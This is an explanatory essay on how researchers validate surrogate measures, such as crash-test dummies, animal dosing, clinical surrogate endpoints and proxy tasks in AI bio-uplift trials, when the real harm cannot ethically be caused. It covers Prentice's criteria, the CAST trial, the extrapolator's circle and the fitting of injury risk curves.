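# Validating surrogate measures when the real harm cannot ethically be elicited

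## What are surrogate measures, and why do some harms have to be studied through them?

A surrogate measure is something researchers measure in place of a harm they cannot measure directly. The target harm is the real harm, such as an injury, poisoning or attack. Car safety, chemical regulation and, more recently, AI safety testing all depend on surrogates because the most direct experiment in each field would mean hurting people.

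In a crash test, engineers run a car into a barrier with a dummy in the seat. The dummy, also called an anthropomorphic test device (ATD), is a mechanical model of a person with sensors that record quantities such as the acceleration of the spine. The target harm is the injury a living occupant would suffer in the same crash.

To study a target harm such as poisoning in people, toxicologists give rats or other animals a range of doses of a chemical and look for the highest dose at which even the most sensitive sign of harm does not appear. According to the National Research Council's *Intentional Human Dosing Studies for EPA Regulatory Purposes* (2004), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) generally starts from that dose when deciding how much pesticide residue may remain in food.

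In a newer case, governments and AI companies worry that a chatbot could help someone with little training to make a biological weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. One group had access to the internet, and the other had access to the internet and leading AI models. Both groups attempted five laboratory tasks over eight weeks without coaching. The tasks used harmless materials to model stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Assessors checked each sample against a fixed standard without knowing which group it came from. Researchers use such trials to measure uplift, the improvement in a person's performance that access to an AI system causes, but the target harm is an attack.

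### Why nobody may cause the harm on purpose

*The Nuremberg Code*, which came out of the trial of Nazi doctors in 1947, requires every subject's voluntary consent. It also prohibits experiments where there is reason to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps," those in which the physicians are also subjects. Researchers therefore could not deliberately put someone in a fatal crash, even if that person consented.

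Whether consent could ever be enough is less settled than the Code suggests. Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, point out that most research regulations set no limit on the risks a consenting adult may take, yet most review committees treat some risks as too high. Libertarians object that the committees take decisions about their own bodies away from competent adults. Utilitarians would accept any risk justified by the benefit to others, if there is no less risky way to achieve that benefit. Segal and Wendler side with the committees. They argue that people make mistakes about their own interests and are better off without the power to authorise someone else to play Russian roulette on them, so consent cannot make such an act permissible.

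This dispute matters a good deal for moderate risks but little for fatal ones. *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies*, an article on the ethics of deliberately infecting volunteers during the COVID-19 pandemic, mentions a 1% risk of death as one suggested ceiling. An experiment meant to produce fatal injuries would far exceed that. Even the utilitarian position gives such an experiment little support, since a workable dummy can provide the benefit with less risk.

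Some deliberate exposure of people to chemicals may be acceptable, because a small enough dose may have no effect. EPA asked the National Research Council for advice after pesticide makers had dosed volunteers, hoping to justify a smaller safety margin. The council's committee accepted some human dosing. If a study would only make a safety limit more accurate, the committee required reasonable certainty that it would not harm participants. It also held that no benefit could justify a study likely to cause lasting harm. The rules that followed, which EPA's *Protections for Subjects in Human Research with Pesticides* summarises, ban intentional exposure of children and of pregnant or nursing women. Regulators therefore lack data from deliberate exposure for some of the people they most want to protect.

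Consent also fails for a biological attack because the people whom the weapon would infect have not agreed to the risk. Novices can consent only to the risks they take on themselves in the laboratory, as participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues did in writing, under a protocol approved by an ethics board. A much milder version of this problem arose when scientists proposed infecting volunteers with the Zika virus, which the volunteers might have passed on. According to The Hastings Center, an expert panel concluded that such a trial might be justifiable in principle if it protected bystanders, but that its social value at the time was too unclear. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, who served on the panel, wrote in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018) that much existing regulation deals poorly with risk to bystanders.

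A realistic test of weapon-making would be far worse. Nearly everyone at risk would be a bystander, and a participant who succeeded would have a weapon and know how to make another.

### A similar body, a similar organism, a similar task

Designers try to match a dummy's mass, shape and stiffness to those of a human body, so that its metal and rubber move under a blow roughly as bone and flesh would. How closely the dummy matches the body's response is called its biofidelity. Cadaver tests, which use donated human bodies (post-mortem human subjects, or PMHS, in the technical literature), start from a much closer match but carry their own ethical conditions. López Valdés, Mascareñas Brito and colleagues (2024), in *The ethics, applications, and contributions of cadaver testing in injury prevention research*, stress the consent of the donor or the next of kin, and found that an independent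 board customarily asks whether a dummy or a computer model could be used instead.

A rat is a poor match for a person in size and shape, but because it is alive, it can absorb a chemical, break it down, fall ill and sometimes recover, which a dummy or dead body cannot. Injury researchers have used anaesthetised animals for a similar reason. Payne, Mitchell and Bibb explain in *Design of Human Surrogates for the Study of Biomechanical Injury* that a living animal lets researchers follow how the body responds after a blow.

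The AI trial uses real people but gives them a surrogate task. This proxy task is a permitted task that researchers use to estimate ability at a harmful one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends proxy tasks because direct measurement raises obvious ethical and security problems, but warns that performance on them does not always predict what people do in real settings. The two tasks have to demand similar skills, and that similarity is harder to inspect than the stiffness of a rib.

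### Chains of surrogates

A dummy does not break, so its readings cannot be matched directly to injuries. *Age-Infusion Approach to Derive Injury Risk Curves for Dummies* (Yoganandan, Banerjee and Pintar, 2015) describes the usual solution, which involves no living people. Researchers put cadavers and a dummy through the same impact and take measurements from the dummy. Examiners then identify the cadavers' injuries by x-ray and autopsy. Analysts combine the injuries and measurements into an injury risk function, a curve that converts a measurement into a probability of injury.

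Crash-test dummies stand in for cadavers, which stand in for living people, and either substitution can fail while the other holds. To check the dummy, researchers average the response curves of several cadavers, draw a band one standard deviation either side of the average, and see whether the dummy's curve stays inside it. A dummy that passes can still mislead, because matching cadavers also means copying the ways they differ from living people. Payne and colleagues note that a dead body has no blood pressure, reflexes or muscle tone, whereas more than half of occupants in frontal crashes brace themselves. Donors also tend to be old, and bone weakens with age. In the side-impact tests that Yoganandan and colleagues analysed, the mean age was 62.

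Pesticide regulation uses a separate safety factor for each link in the inference from animals to people. EPA takes the dose that caused no harm in animals and by default divides it by 10, in case the average person is more sensitive than the animal. It divides by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than average, and by up to another 10 for fetuses and children. Permitted exposure can therefore be a thousand times lower than the harmless animal dose. EPA changes these factors when it has evidence for a better figure. Without such evidence, dividing by 10 allows for doubt about a link but doesn't test it.

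The AI chain can start further back, with a written biology test for the model. A good score stands in for useful help at the bench, separate bench tasks stand in for a complete project, and the project stands in for an attack. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks differed from a complete project. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the stages into one continuous piece of work, and some tasks were simpler than they would be in a real project. The biological materials in the different tasks were deliberately unconnected, which made the trial safer but less like the project it modelled. AI models from the summer of 2025 also now have to stand in for much stronger ones, which adds another link to the chain.

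### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeating it on the same thing gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Reliability is comparatively easy to check by repeating the test, and engineers can build it in. Payne and colleagues call repeatability the main design goal for dummies and other synthetic surrogates.

Their review also has a good example of why repeatability isn't enough. One test in the European standard for football shin guards drops a one-kilogram striker onto the guard at two metres per second, a blow of about 2 joules. The review's estimate for the hardest shin-on-shin collisions in play is 586 joules. In such standards, the "leg" is typically a steel anvil fixed to a massive concrete base, which cannot recoil as a leg does. A laboratory could get the same result every time and still learn little about what happens to a player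 in a hard tackle.

Cadavers have the right anatomy but give less reliable readings, because they differ in age, size and bone strength, and because researchers who are short of specimens often strike the same one several times, weakening it. Poor reliability also reduces validity, since a reading that varies for reasons unrelated to the blow cannot track the injury closely. Even with perfect reliability, researchers would need to compare the surrogate with the target harm, or give a good argument for accepting some other comparison. Statisticians have proposed formal criteria for that step.

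Two proportions describe how well a yes-or-no surrogate agrees with the truth. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it clears. The counts below are invented and describe an animal test of 1,000 chemicals, 200 of which poison people at the exposures in question.

| | Poisons people | Harmless to people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
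| Test flags the chemical | 160 | 200 | 360 |
| Test clears the chemical | 40 | 600 | 640 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 160 out of 200, or 80%, and specificity is 600 out of 800, or 75%. The chance that a flagged chemical is poisonous is a different figure, 160 out of 360, or 44%. It also depends on how common poisons are in the batch. If only 20 of the 1,000 chemicals were poisonous, the same test would flag 16 of them along with 245 harmless ones, so about 6% of the flagged chemicals would be poisonous.

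The 40 missed chemicals injure people, while the 200 false alarms keep useful products off the market. A regulator who makes the test stricter usually misses fewer harmful chemicals but gets more false alarms.

Filling in the table requires knowing which chemicals poison people, and a second animal test cannot establish that.

### The human evidence that remains

Some of the evidence on crash injury comes from volunteers whom researchers expose to forces below the level of injury. The US Air Force colonel John Stapp rode a rocket sled himself, and *Development and Validation of Dummies and Human Models Used in Crash Test* credits those rides with data on tolerance of acceleration that injury researchers later used widely. Present-day volunteer tests run at low speed and, according to Payne and colleagues, below the pain threshold. They capture muscle activity and reflexes, which cadavers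 lack. But a body's response to a mild impact is a poor guide to its response to a violent one, so volunteer tests leave a gap in the data at the forces where injury begins.

Toxicology studies span a comparable range. The National Research Council distinguished studies that track how the body handles a very low dose, studies that look for a change in a biological marker without symptoms, and studies that cause temporary ill effects. Infection research sometimes accepts more severe symptoms in volunteers. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes many designs as fairly likely to cause severe but short-lived symptoms, with no reported deaths and very few lasting harms.

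When researchers cannot ethically cause a harm, they depend on field data, meaning records of harm that occurred outside any experiment. Crash investigators see real injuries in people, but they have to reconstruct the forces that a laboratory would have measured. For chemicals, the sources are case reports, observational studies and epidemiology, including accidental poisonings and exposures at work, where researchers often have to guess the dose. Researchers have good reason to use laboratory surrogates as well, because these let them measure the force or dose, although the harm it would cause in a person is less certain than in field data.

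Researchers have much less evidence about AI-assisted biological attacks. Studies with volunteers can measure how much AI helps with harmless work. Past attacks are few, and the best known, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, came two decades before chatbots could have helped, so the case files contain no evidence of what a chatbot would have added.

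## What would show that a surrogate tracks a harm?

Medicine is a good place to look for an answer, because medical researchers can usually wait for the true outcome and compare the surrogate with it. A trial of a heart drug may need thousands of patients and several years before enough people have died to show whether the drug saves lives, whereas blood pressure may change within weeks. When researchers infer the drug's effect on deaths from its effect on blood pressure, medical statisticians call blood pressure the surrogate endpoint and death the true endpoint. They usually use the surrogate to save time and money, so other researchers can still count the deaths.

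### Prentice's criteria

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) gave the first formal definition of a surrogate endpoint. Other statisticians had accepted a surrogate if it correlated well with the true endpoint and had a plausible biological link to it. Prentice's stricter definition requires that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint.

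To let researchers check this against data, Prentice stated conditions on the death rate. Let Z be the treatment a patient receives, S the record of the patient's surrogate measurements up to time t, and λ(t) the death rate at time t among patients still alive. In slightly simplified notation, with the vertical bar meaning "given", the main condition is

λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

Once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurements, knowing the treatment must not improve their prediction of the risk of death. Two patients with the same history of blood pressure must face the same risk, even if only one of them took a drug. The surrogate must also carry some information about the risk, a condition written λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t), where λ(t) is the risk of death at time t and S is the history of surrogate measurements. Prentice also had to exclude treatments whose effects on the surrogate cancel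 out exactly, raising the risk of some patients as much as they lower the risk of others.

*Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* turns the criteria into checks on trial data. Researchers check that vaccination reduces disease, that it changes the surrogate (an antibody level, for example) and that the surrogate is related to protection. They also check Prentice's equation, which requires the surrogate to account for the whole effect of the vaccine.

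Prentice's own worked example shows how hard that is. Researchers wanted to judge breast cancer screening by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. Let a be the death rate among women who have had such a diagnosis, b the rate among women who have not, and p the share who have not. The overall death rate is then

a − (a − b)p

Counting advanced cancers is enough if screening can reduce deaths only by lowering the share of cancers that are advanced, without changing how deadly advanced or other cancers are. The definition of "advanced" must therefore be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out kill almost nobody, but narrow enough that an advanced cancer is equally deadly in screened and unscreened women. A definition that meets the first requirement may be too broad to meet the second.

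Under the criteria, whether a surrogate is valid also depends on which treatments are being compared. Prentice noted that blood pressure might serve for comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. A record of smoking might work for comparing two anti-smoking courses, but it would be useless for testing a pill meant to prevent lung cancer. By the same reasoning, evidence that a dummy's chest reading tracks injury from seat belts would not show that it tracks injury from airbags.

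Researchers can test the main equation in a trial that records both endpoints, by checking whether treatment still predicts death after they adjust for the surrogate. A small trial may lack the statistical power to detect a remaining effect, a problem that *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* lists among the main difficulties. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns of another problem, which a larger trial would not fix: the usual model leaves out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, so a surrogate can pass without playing any causal part. The result can be a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

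Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogate measures. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, the treated group ended up with better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol than the comparison group, but without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

### Comparing effects across many trials

Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, suggested that Prentice's definition may have made people too pessimistic about surrogates. A surrogate that misses part of a treatment's effect could still be useful if researchers knew how much it usually missed.

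*Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) defines a treatment's "relative effect" as the ratio β/α, where α is its effect on the surrogate and β is its effect on the true endpoint. Researchers who know this ratio can measure α for a new drug and predict β. The prediction assumes that the ratio is the same for the new drug, which a single trial cannot show because it gives only one ratio.

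Statisticians therefore turned to collections of trials. They estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the real outcome in each trial, plot one against the other and see how closely the points follow a line. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a dozen trials every 10-point fall in blood pressure came with a 20% fall in strokes. A new drug that lowered blood pressure by 5 points would then be predicted to reduce strokes by about 10%, and the scatter of the earlier trials around the line would show how reliable that prediction is.

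*Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, by Molenberghs, Alonso Abad and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of validation that are easy to confuse. Individual-level validation tests whether patients with better surrogate readings do better, and trial-level validation tests whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Only a strong association at the trial level justifies judging a new treatment by the surrogate. A strong association at the individual level is much easier to find, since any group of patients under observation can supply the data.

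Each trial contributes one point to the plot, so the method needs many trials that measured both endpoints. It also does not remove Prentice's worry about new treatments, because a drug that works in a new way may fall far from the line fitted to older drugs.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who have them are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs would also prevent sudden deaths, as seemed likely.

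The investigators recruited 2,309 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms (*Preliminary report*, 1989). Each patient first took one or more of three drugs openly while a portable monitor recorded the heartbeat. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients (75%), and only these patients entered the main trial. The investigators then randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. So every patient in the drug group was taking a drug that had already suppressed the surrogate, their extra beats. The table gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months.

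| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The trial's safety board saw these figures in April 1989, "to its surprise" (editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*), and the investigators stopped both drugs. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). The investigators continued testing the third drug, moricizine, until 1991, when they stopped early. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or suffered a cardiac arrest, against 3 of 660 without it.

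Extra beats can predict death without causing it. A heart attack that does a lot of damage may cause both the extra beats and the later death, and a drug that removes the beats does not repair the damage. This common cause would explain why the drugs did no good, but not why they killed people. They must also have done harm by some route that bypassed the surrogate, and in 1991 the investigators did not know what it was. Prentice's equation holds only if there is no such route, because it requires a patient with few extra beats to face the same risk with or without the drug.

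Comparing the drugs with placebo and counting deaths exposed a harm that better observation of the surrogate would not have revealed. In CAST and its successor, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40% less risk of dying from arrhythmia than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. After researchers adjusted for age, heart failure and other factors, the risk was still about a third lower. A good response probably identified patients who were at lower risk to begin with, but a doctor who compared patients by how well they responded could easily have concluded that suppression was saving lives.

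### When nobody can produce the outcome

Prentice's equation and the cross-trial method both assess criterion validity, which is agreement between a measure and the outcome it is supposed to predict. They need experiments that record the outcome, and nobody can run those for fatal crashes, poisonings or biological attacks.

Psychologists have long had a related problem, because no single observable outcome amounts to intelligence or anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that when no available criterion is good enough, researchers should set out a theory of the quality they want to measure, use it to predict how the test ought to behave, and check as many of those predictions as they can. If a test measures anxiety, groups that ought to differ in anxiety should get different scores, and scores should change after experiences that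 ought to make people more or less anxious. Researchers can also watch how people arrive at their answers, in case the test depends on something else, such as reading speed. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of connections between the quality and the observations a nomological network. Construct validity is how strongly all the evidence together supports the claim that the test measures that quality.

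People can come to trust a test more than the standard first used to support it. Early intelligence tests gained acceptance because their scores agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils, but Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that psychologists no longer reject a high score because a few teachers think the child is stupid. Toxicologists who judge new tests against old animal results face a similar situation, since those results can also be wrong.

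A simple prediction for a crash dummy would be that chest readings rise with impact speed. If such a prediction fails, the measure, the theory or the test procedure may be at fault, and the failure alone does not show which. Success is also ambiguous, because a chest reading that rises with speed might track the force on the ribs or only the overall severity of the crash.

Construct validity can make a surrogate more credible, and a failed prediction can expose a bad one, but many successful predictions can still leave the most important one untested, as happened before CAST. Doctors had evidence that extra heartbeats predicted sudden death and that the drugs reliably suppressed them, along with a plausible account of how the beats led to death. Each of these findings was correct or at least reasonable, but none showed how the drugs affected survival.

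### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers who use animals or models usually defend them by resemblance. They argue, for example, that a rat's liver does much the same job as a human liver, so a chemical that damages one will probably damage the other. The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks criticized this reasoning in the 1990s. Green explains in *Animal Models of Human Disease* that they accepted animals as a good source of hypotheses about people, but denied that shared ancestry justifies using animals to test those hypotheses.

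In *Causal Disanalogy I*, LaFollette and Shanks argue that organs can do the same job by different means. Rats, pigs and people all get rid of the chemical phenol by attaching another molecule to it so that it dissolves in water. People attach sulphate to about 80% of it and rats to about 45%, while pigs almost always use a different molecule. Someone who knew only that all three species can dispose of phenol would miss these differences. LaFollette and Shanks use the term "strong models" for animals whose causal workings are supposed to match the human ones. To know that an animal is a strong model, a researcher would have to rule out every difference that matters, and the obvious way to find those differences is to study people.

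Daniel Steel, also a philosopher, called this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, states it compactly. Suppose experiments on animals show that X causes Y by way of Z:

X → Z → Y

Suppose a study finds that X causes Y through Z in animals. Before applying this finding to people, researchers want to know whether the same mechanism operates in them. If they show that X causes Z and Z causes Y in people, they have already shown that X causes Y in people, and the animal study was unnecessary. Without that evidence, they are assuming the similarity they needed to show.

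Injury researchers and AI evaluators can face the same circular problem, because directly validating a surrogate would require producing the harm it is meant to avoid. For example, the most direct proof that a harmless laboratory task demands the same skills as making a weapon would be to see who succeeds at both.

### Steel's reply: compare only the doubtful steps

Researchers usually know something about the target, and Steel's solution is to use that knowledge well. *Models and mechanisms* requires any account of animal extrapolation to work even when animals and people differ in ways that matter, and to work with limited information about people. In Steel's method, comparative process tracing, researchers first work out the mechanism step by step in the animal, where they are free to experiment. They then compare the animal with people only at the steps where a significant difference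 is likely.

A well-chosen comparison can cover several steps at once. Suppose a chemical causes cancer through a chain of events:

exposure → A → B → E → cancer

If every path from exposure to cancer goes through E, E is a bottleneck. Researchers who find that exposure produces E in people do not need to examine the earlier steps, A and B, separately. Those steps either work as they do in the animal or differ too little to prevent E.

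Steel's example is aflatoxin B1, a poison that certain moulds produce. It causes liver cancer in rats, but mice resist it. Liver cancer was more common in people who had been exposed to aflatoxin, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Researchers could not feed people aflatoxin to find out whether it causes liver cancer in humans, so they had to decide whether people respond to it more like rats or mice.

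Aflatoxin B1 does little harm until the body converts it into a reactive form, as Eaton (2025) explains in a review of sixty years of research. Mice, rats and people all carry out this conversion in a similar way, though mice do it faster, according to a passage from Steel's book quoted in Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Although faster conversion alone would put mice in more danger than rats, the important difference is that mouse livers neutralise the reactive form extremely well, while rat and human livers do not. What remains of the reactive form attaches to DNA and causes a characteristic mutation, which researchers found in living rats and in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concluded that the rat was a better model for humans than the mouse.

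Trott adds that the human cells showed more of this DNA damage than the rat cells did, which suggests that tests on rats may underestimate the danger to people. But the setting might explain part of the gap, because only the human cells were studied in a dish, while the rat cells were in the animal. A fairer comparison would include rat cells in a dish.

The contrast between rats and mice has held up. Hassan, Gerdemann and colleagues also describe mice as more resistant to aflatoxin than rats (*Integrated data from intravital imaging and HPLC–MS/MS analysis reveal large interspecies differences*). But aflatoxin has caused cancer in infant mice, so whether the mouse is a bad model depends partly on its age.

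### Does the aflatoxin case escape the circle?

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, say it does not. They point out that Steel relied on studies of human material for both the step where the species were alike and the step where they differed. They argue that these human studies made the rodent studies redundant.

This objection goes too far. Howick and colleagues themselves complain that the human evidence on the neutralising step came from blood samples in a laboratory and involved no clinical outcomes. If so, that evidence could not have shown by itself that aflatoxin gives people cancer. The rat studies showed the remaining steps, from DNA damage to a tumour in a living animal. Both sets of studies were needed, and to that extent the objection fails against Steel.

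His solution checks the steps before a bottleneck by comparing species there, but researchers must still assume that the step after it works the same way in people and that they have identified the bottleneck correctly. Howick and colleagues use CAST to make this objection. Doctors thought they understood how the drugs affected the heart, but the drugs caused deaths by a route nobody had considered, which no comparison of known steps would have uncovered.

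A mechanism that researchers isolate in a laboratory may behave differently in a whole person. St John's wort, a herbal remedy, stimulates liver enzymes that break down many steroids, but in a clinical study it did not lower the levels of the steroids tested, presumably because the body compensated. Drugs can also have opposite effects in different patients, as when epilepsy drugs cause seizures in some. So even a mechanism that two populations share may produce different results in them.

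Knowledge of mechanisms is more useful for warning of harm than for ruling it out. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and liver function declines in frail old people, so Howick and colleagues think doctors should have suspected the danger. One known difference at an important step was enough to justify caution, but ruling out harm would have required confidence about every step, including any that nobody had thought of.

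Some philosophers are more hopeful. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, which draws on the history of statins, argues that extrapolation becomes more reliable the more directly researchers establish that the mechanisms are similar. Comparative process tracing is one of the four strategies it describes. The others are generalising from past successes, reasoning from evolutionary relationships, and looking for results that hold up across different models. Reiss (2017) questions the usual picture, in which researchers establish a result in a model and then extend it to the target. They could instead start with the question about people and gather all the relevant evidence, including animal results. The case against aflatoxin seems closer to this approach, since it drew on rodents, human cells and surveys of exposed populations.

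### Size, and harms that have not happened yet

Even a successful comparison of mechanisms leaves out something regulators need. Steel's method supports conclusions about whether a cause has an effect in people, and a safety limit also depends on how large the effect is. Khosrowi shows the difficulty with a simple equation, which is easy to put in toxicological terms. Let X be the dose, Y the harm and W some characteristic that changes how much harm a dose does, such as liver function:

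Y = c + bX + gWX

Leaving random variation aside, each extra unit of dose adds b + gW to the harm, where W is liver function. Researchers can measure W in people without exposing them to the poison, then adjust the animal result for the difference in W between animals and people. The adjustment is correct only if b and g are the same in people as in animals. The direct way to find g in people is to vary the dose and measure the harm, which would be unethical.

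Khosrowi also distinguishes "attributive" from "predictive" extrapolation, which matters a great deal for the harms in question here. Steel's aflatoxin case was attributive because people had already eaten aflatoxin and already had liver cancer, and researchers wanted to know whether the aflatoxin had caused the cancer. Surveys showed that the link persisted after researchers took hepatitis B into account, which gave them human evidence independent of the comparison with rats. In predictive extrapolation, neither the cause nor its effect has yet occurred in the target population, so no such survey data exist.

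His example is a plan to give out bed nets against malaria. The nets may have worked in one country, but only because people there hung them over their beds. In another country, people might use them for fishing. If nobody there has ever received a net, researchers can't tell from existing malaria data which use is more likely. They can still test parts of the causal chain, such as whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes. They can also ask people what they would do with a net, though people may misjudge their own behaviour or have reasons to mislead.

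Field data exist for crash injuries and many poisonings, so they are closer to the aflatoxin case. A biological attack with a chatbot's help is closer to the bed net case, because researchers can test separate skills and ask experts how they fit together, but cannot check whether those skills combined would produce the harm.

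## How is a crash dummy's reading turned into a risk of injury?

When a car hits a barrier in a crash test, a sensor might measure 30 millimetres of compression in the dummy's chest. Engineers want to know how likely a person in that seat would have been to suffer a serious injury. To find out, researchers study how volunteers, cadavers and dummies respond to impacts, then fit an injury risk function to the dummy's readings and the cadavers' injuries. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes American car safety standards, has run or funded many of these experiments.

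### From human bodies to a dummy

Volunteers ride test sleds at speeds too low to injure them and can wear sensors only on the outside of their bodies. Most are military personnel, who may not be typical of adults in general, as Eppinger, Sun and colleagues (1999) point out in *Development of Improved Injury Criteria for the Assessment of Advanced Automotive Restraint Systems*.

For more violent impacts, researchers belt a cadaver into a seat on a sled and reproduce the deceleration of a crash. They can also fix markers to the ribs to record how far the chest compresses.

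The dummy's designers then use the recorded responses as a target. Because bodies differ in size, researchers first adjust each response for characteristics such as body mass or chest depth, so that all the curves describe a person of standard size. They then draw a band, called a corridor, around the curves, and the dummy's response should stay inside it.

How researchers draw the corridor matters, as Hynd, Carroll and colleagues (2013) explain in *Biofidelity requirements for the THORAX project*, part of a European effort to improve dummies' chests. A corridor that runs from the lowest response to the highest may be too wide to guide a designer. One that extends a standard deviation either side of the average can be too narrow for any dummy to stay inside if the few cadavers in the sample happened to respond alike. A small sample can therefore set a stricter target than a large one, even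 though it is weaker evidence.

Hynd and colleagues give two reasons for wanting biofidelity. A dummy has to push against the seat belt and airbag much as a person would, or the restraints will behave differently in the test. Its body must also respond like a human body, or its readings will have little to do with injury. The group found no ideal data for modern restraints, which combine carefully matched airbags with belts that tighten and then yield. They settled for a broad set of older test conditions, in the hope that a dummy that did well across all of them would also do well in a modern car.

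Researchers have very little data on children, so they usually extrapolate from other bodies, treating the two bodies as scale models of each other. If one body is twice as long as the other and its tissue is three times as stiff, the larger body needs 2² × 3 = 12 times the force to produce the same stress. Eppinger and colleagues warn that the results become less accurate the further real bodies depart from this assumption.

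The Hybrid III, the average-male dummy that NHTSA adopted for frontal crash tests in 1986, measures chest compression at one point, the breastbone. A newer dummy, THOR, measures it at four points and in three dimensions, according to NHTSA's proposal to add THOR to US regulations, *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; THOR 50th Percentile Adult Male Test Dummy* (2023).

A dummy that responds more like a human body does not necessarily predict injury better. In *Assessment of Thoracic Response and Injury Risk Using the Hybrid III, THOR-M*, Albert, Beeman and Kemper (2018) ran 20 sled tests with dummies and cadavers. The Hybrid III's chest compression was slightly closer to the cadavers', but THOR and its proposed injury criteria better predicted the cadavers' injuries.

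### Pairing a dummy's readings with a cadaver's injuries

Lee and Craig of NHTSA show how the pairing works in a preliminary workshop paper, *Thoracic Injury Criteria Considerations for the THOR 5th ATD*. They wanted a risk function for a version of THOR that represents a small woman. NHTSA had put 31 cadavers of small women through 37 sled tests, at speeds from 10 to 48 km/h and with several seat and restraint arrangements. In 19 tests the cadaver had three or more broken ribs, which counts as a serious injury, grade 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS). The scale runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal).

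Researchers then tested the dummy three times in each set of conditions and recorded the largest compression at any of its four measuring points. Lee and Craig matched each cadaver's injury with the dummy's reading from the same conditions.

None of these results shows exactly how much compression it took to cause a serious injury. If the dummy reads 25 millimetres in conditions that left a cadaver without serious injury, that cadaver's threshold on the dummy's scale must be above 25. Statisticians call this result right-censored. If the dummy reads 40 in conditions that did cause a serious injury, the threshold could be anywhere up to 40, because a chest keeps compressing after its ribs break. This result is left-censored. Six of the cadavers went through two tests, a slow one without serious injury and a faster one with it, so their thresholds lie between the two readings and are interval-censored.

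Some experiments find the exact injury threshold. *Rib Cortical Bone Fracture Risk as a Function of Age and Rib Strain* used measurements of the strain at which rib bone failed in samples from 58 donors aged 17 to 99. But loading a piece of bone in a testing machine is very different from loading a whole chest with a seat belt.

Treating the readings from injured cases as thresholds would make people seem tougher than they are, because many of those ribs broke before the recorded reading was reached. Albert and colleagues found an error in this direction when they applied existing cadaver criteria to their own tests. The criteria overestimated the compression needed for a severe injury and so underestimated the risk. The group noted that these criteria came from censored data.

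Survival analysis avoids the mistake. Medical statisticians use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, so that the trial shows only a minimum survival time. Injury researchers replace time with load. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at or below a load x, which is also the risk of injury at that load. The probability of each kind of result is then:

| Result | Probability |
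|---|---|
| No injury at load x | 1 − F(x) |
| Injury at load x | F(x) |
| No injury at load x₁, injury at a higher load x₂ | F(x₂) − F(x₁) |

Analysts choose a family of curves and find the member that makes the observed results most probable. Lee and Craig used the Weibull family and obtained

F(x) = 1 − e^(−(x/34.457)^3.313)

where x is the dummy's largest chest compression in millimetres. The risk of serious injury comes to 15% at 20 millimetres, 47% at 30 and 81% at 40.

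Logistic regression, a simpler method that uses only whether an injury occurred, gives almost the same figures here (16%, 48% and 81%). But it gives a 0.8% risk of injury when the chest has not compressed at all, whereas the Weibull curve starts at zero. Ordinary logistic regression also treats two tests on one body as if they came from two people, so it ignores the fact that the body's injury threshold lies between the two test levels.

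The choice of method for constructing an injury risk curve matters more when data are scarce. The older Mertz-Weber method uses only the lowest load that caused an injury and the highest load that did not. Eppinger and colleagues noted that it could produce a significantly different curve from logistic regression on the same data. BSI's *Procedure to construct injury risk curves for the evaluation of road user protection in crash tests* recommends survival analysis as a common method, partly so that safety thresholds do not depend on each analyst's choice of method.

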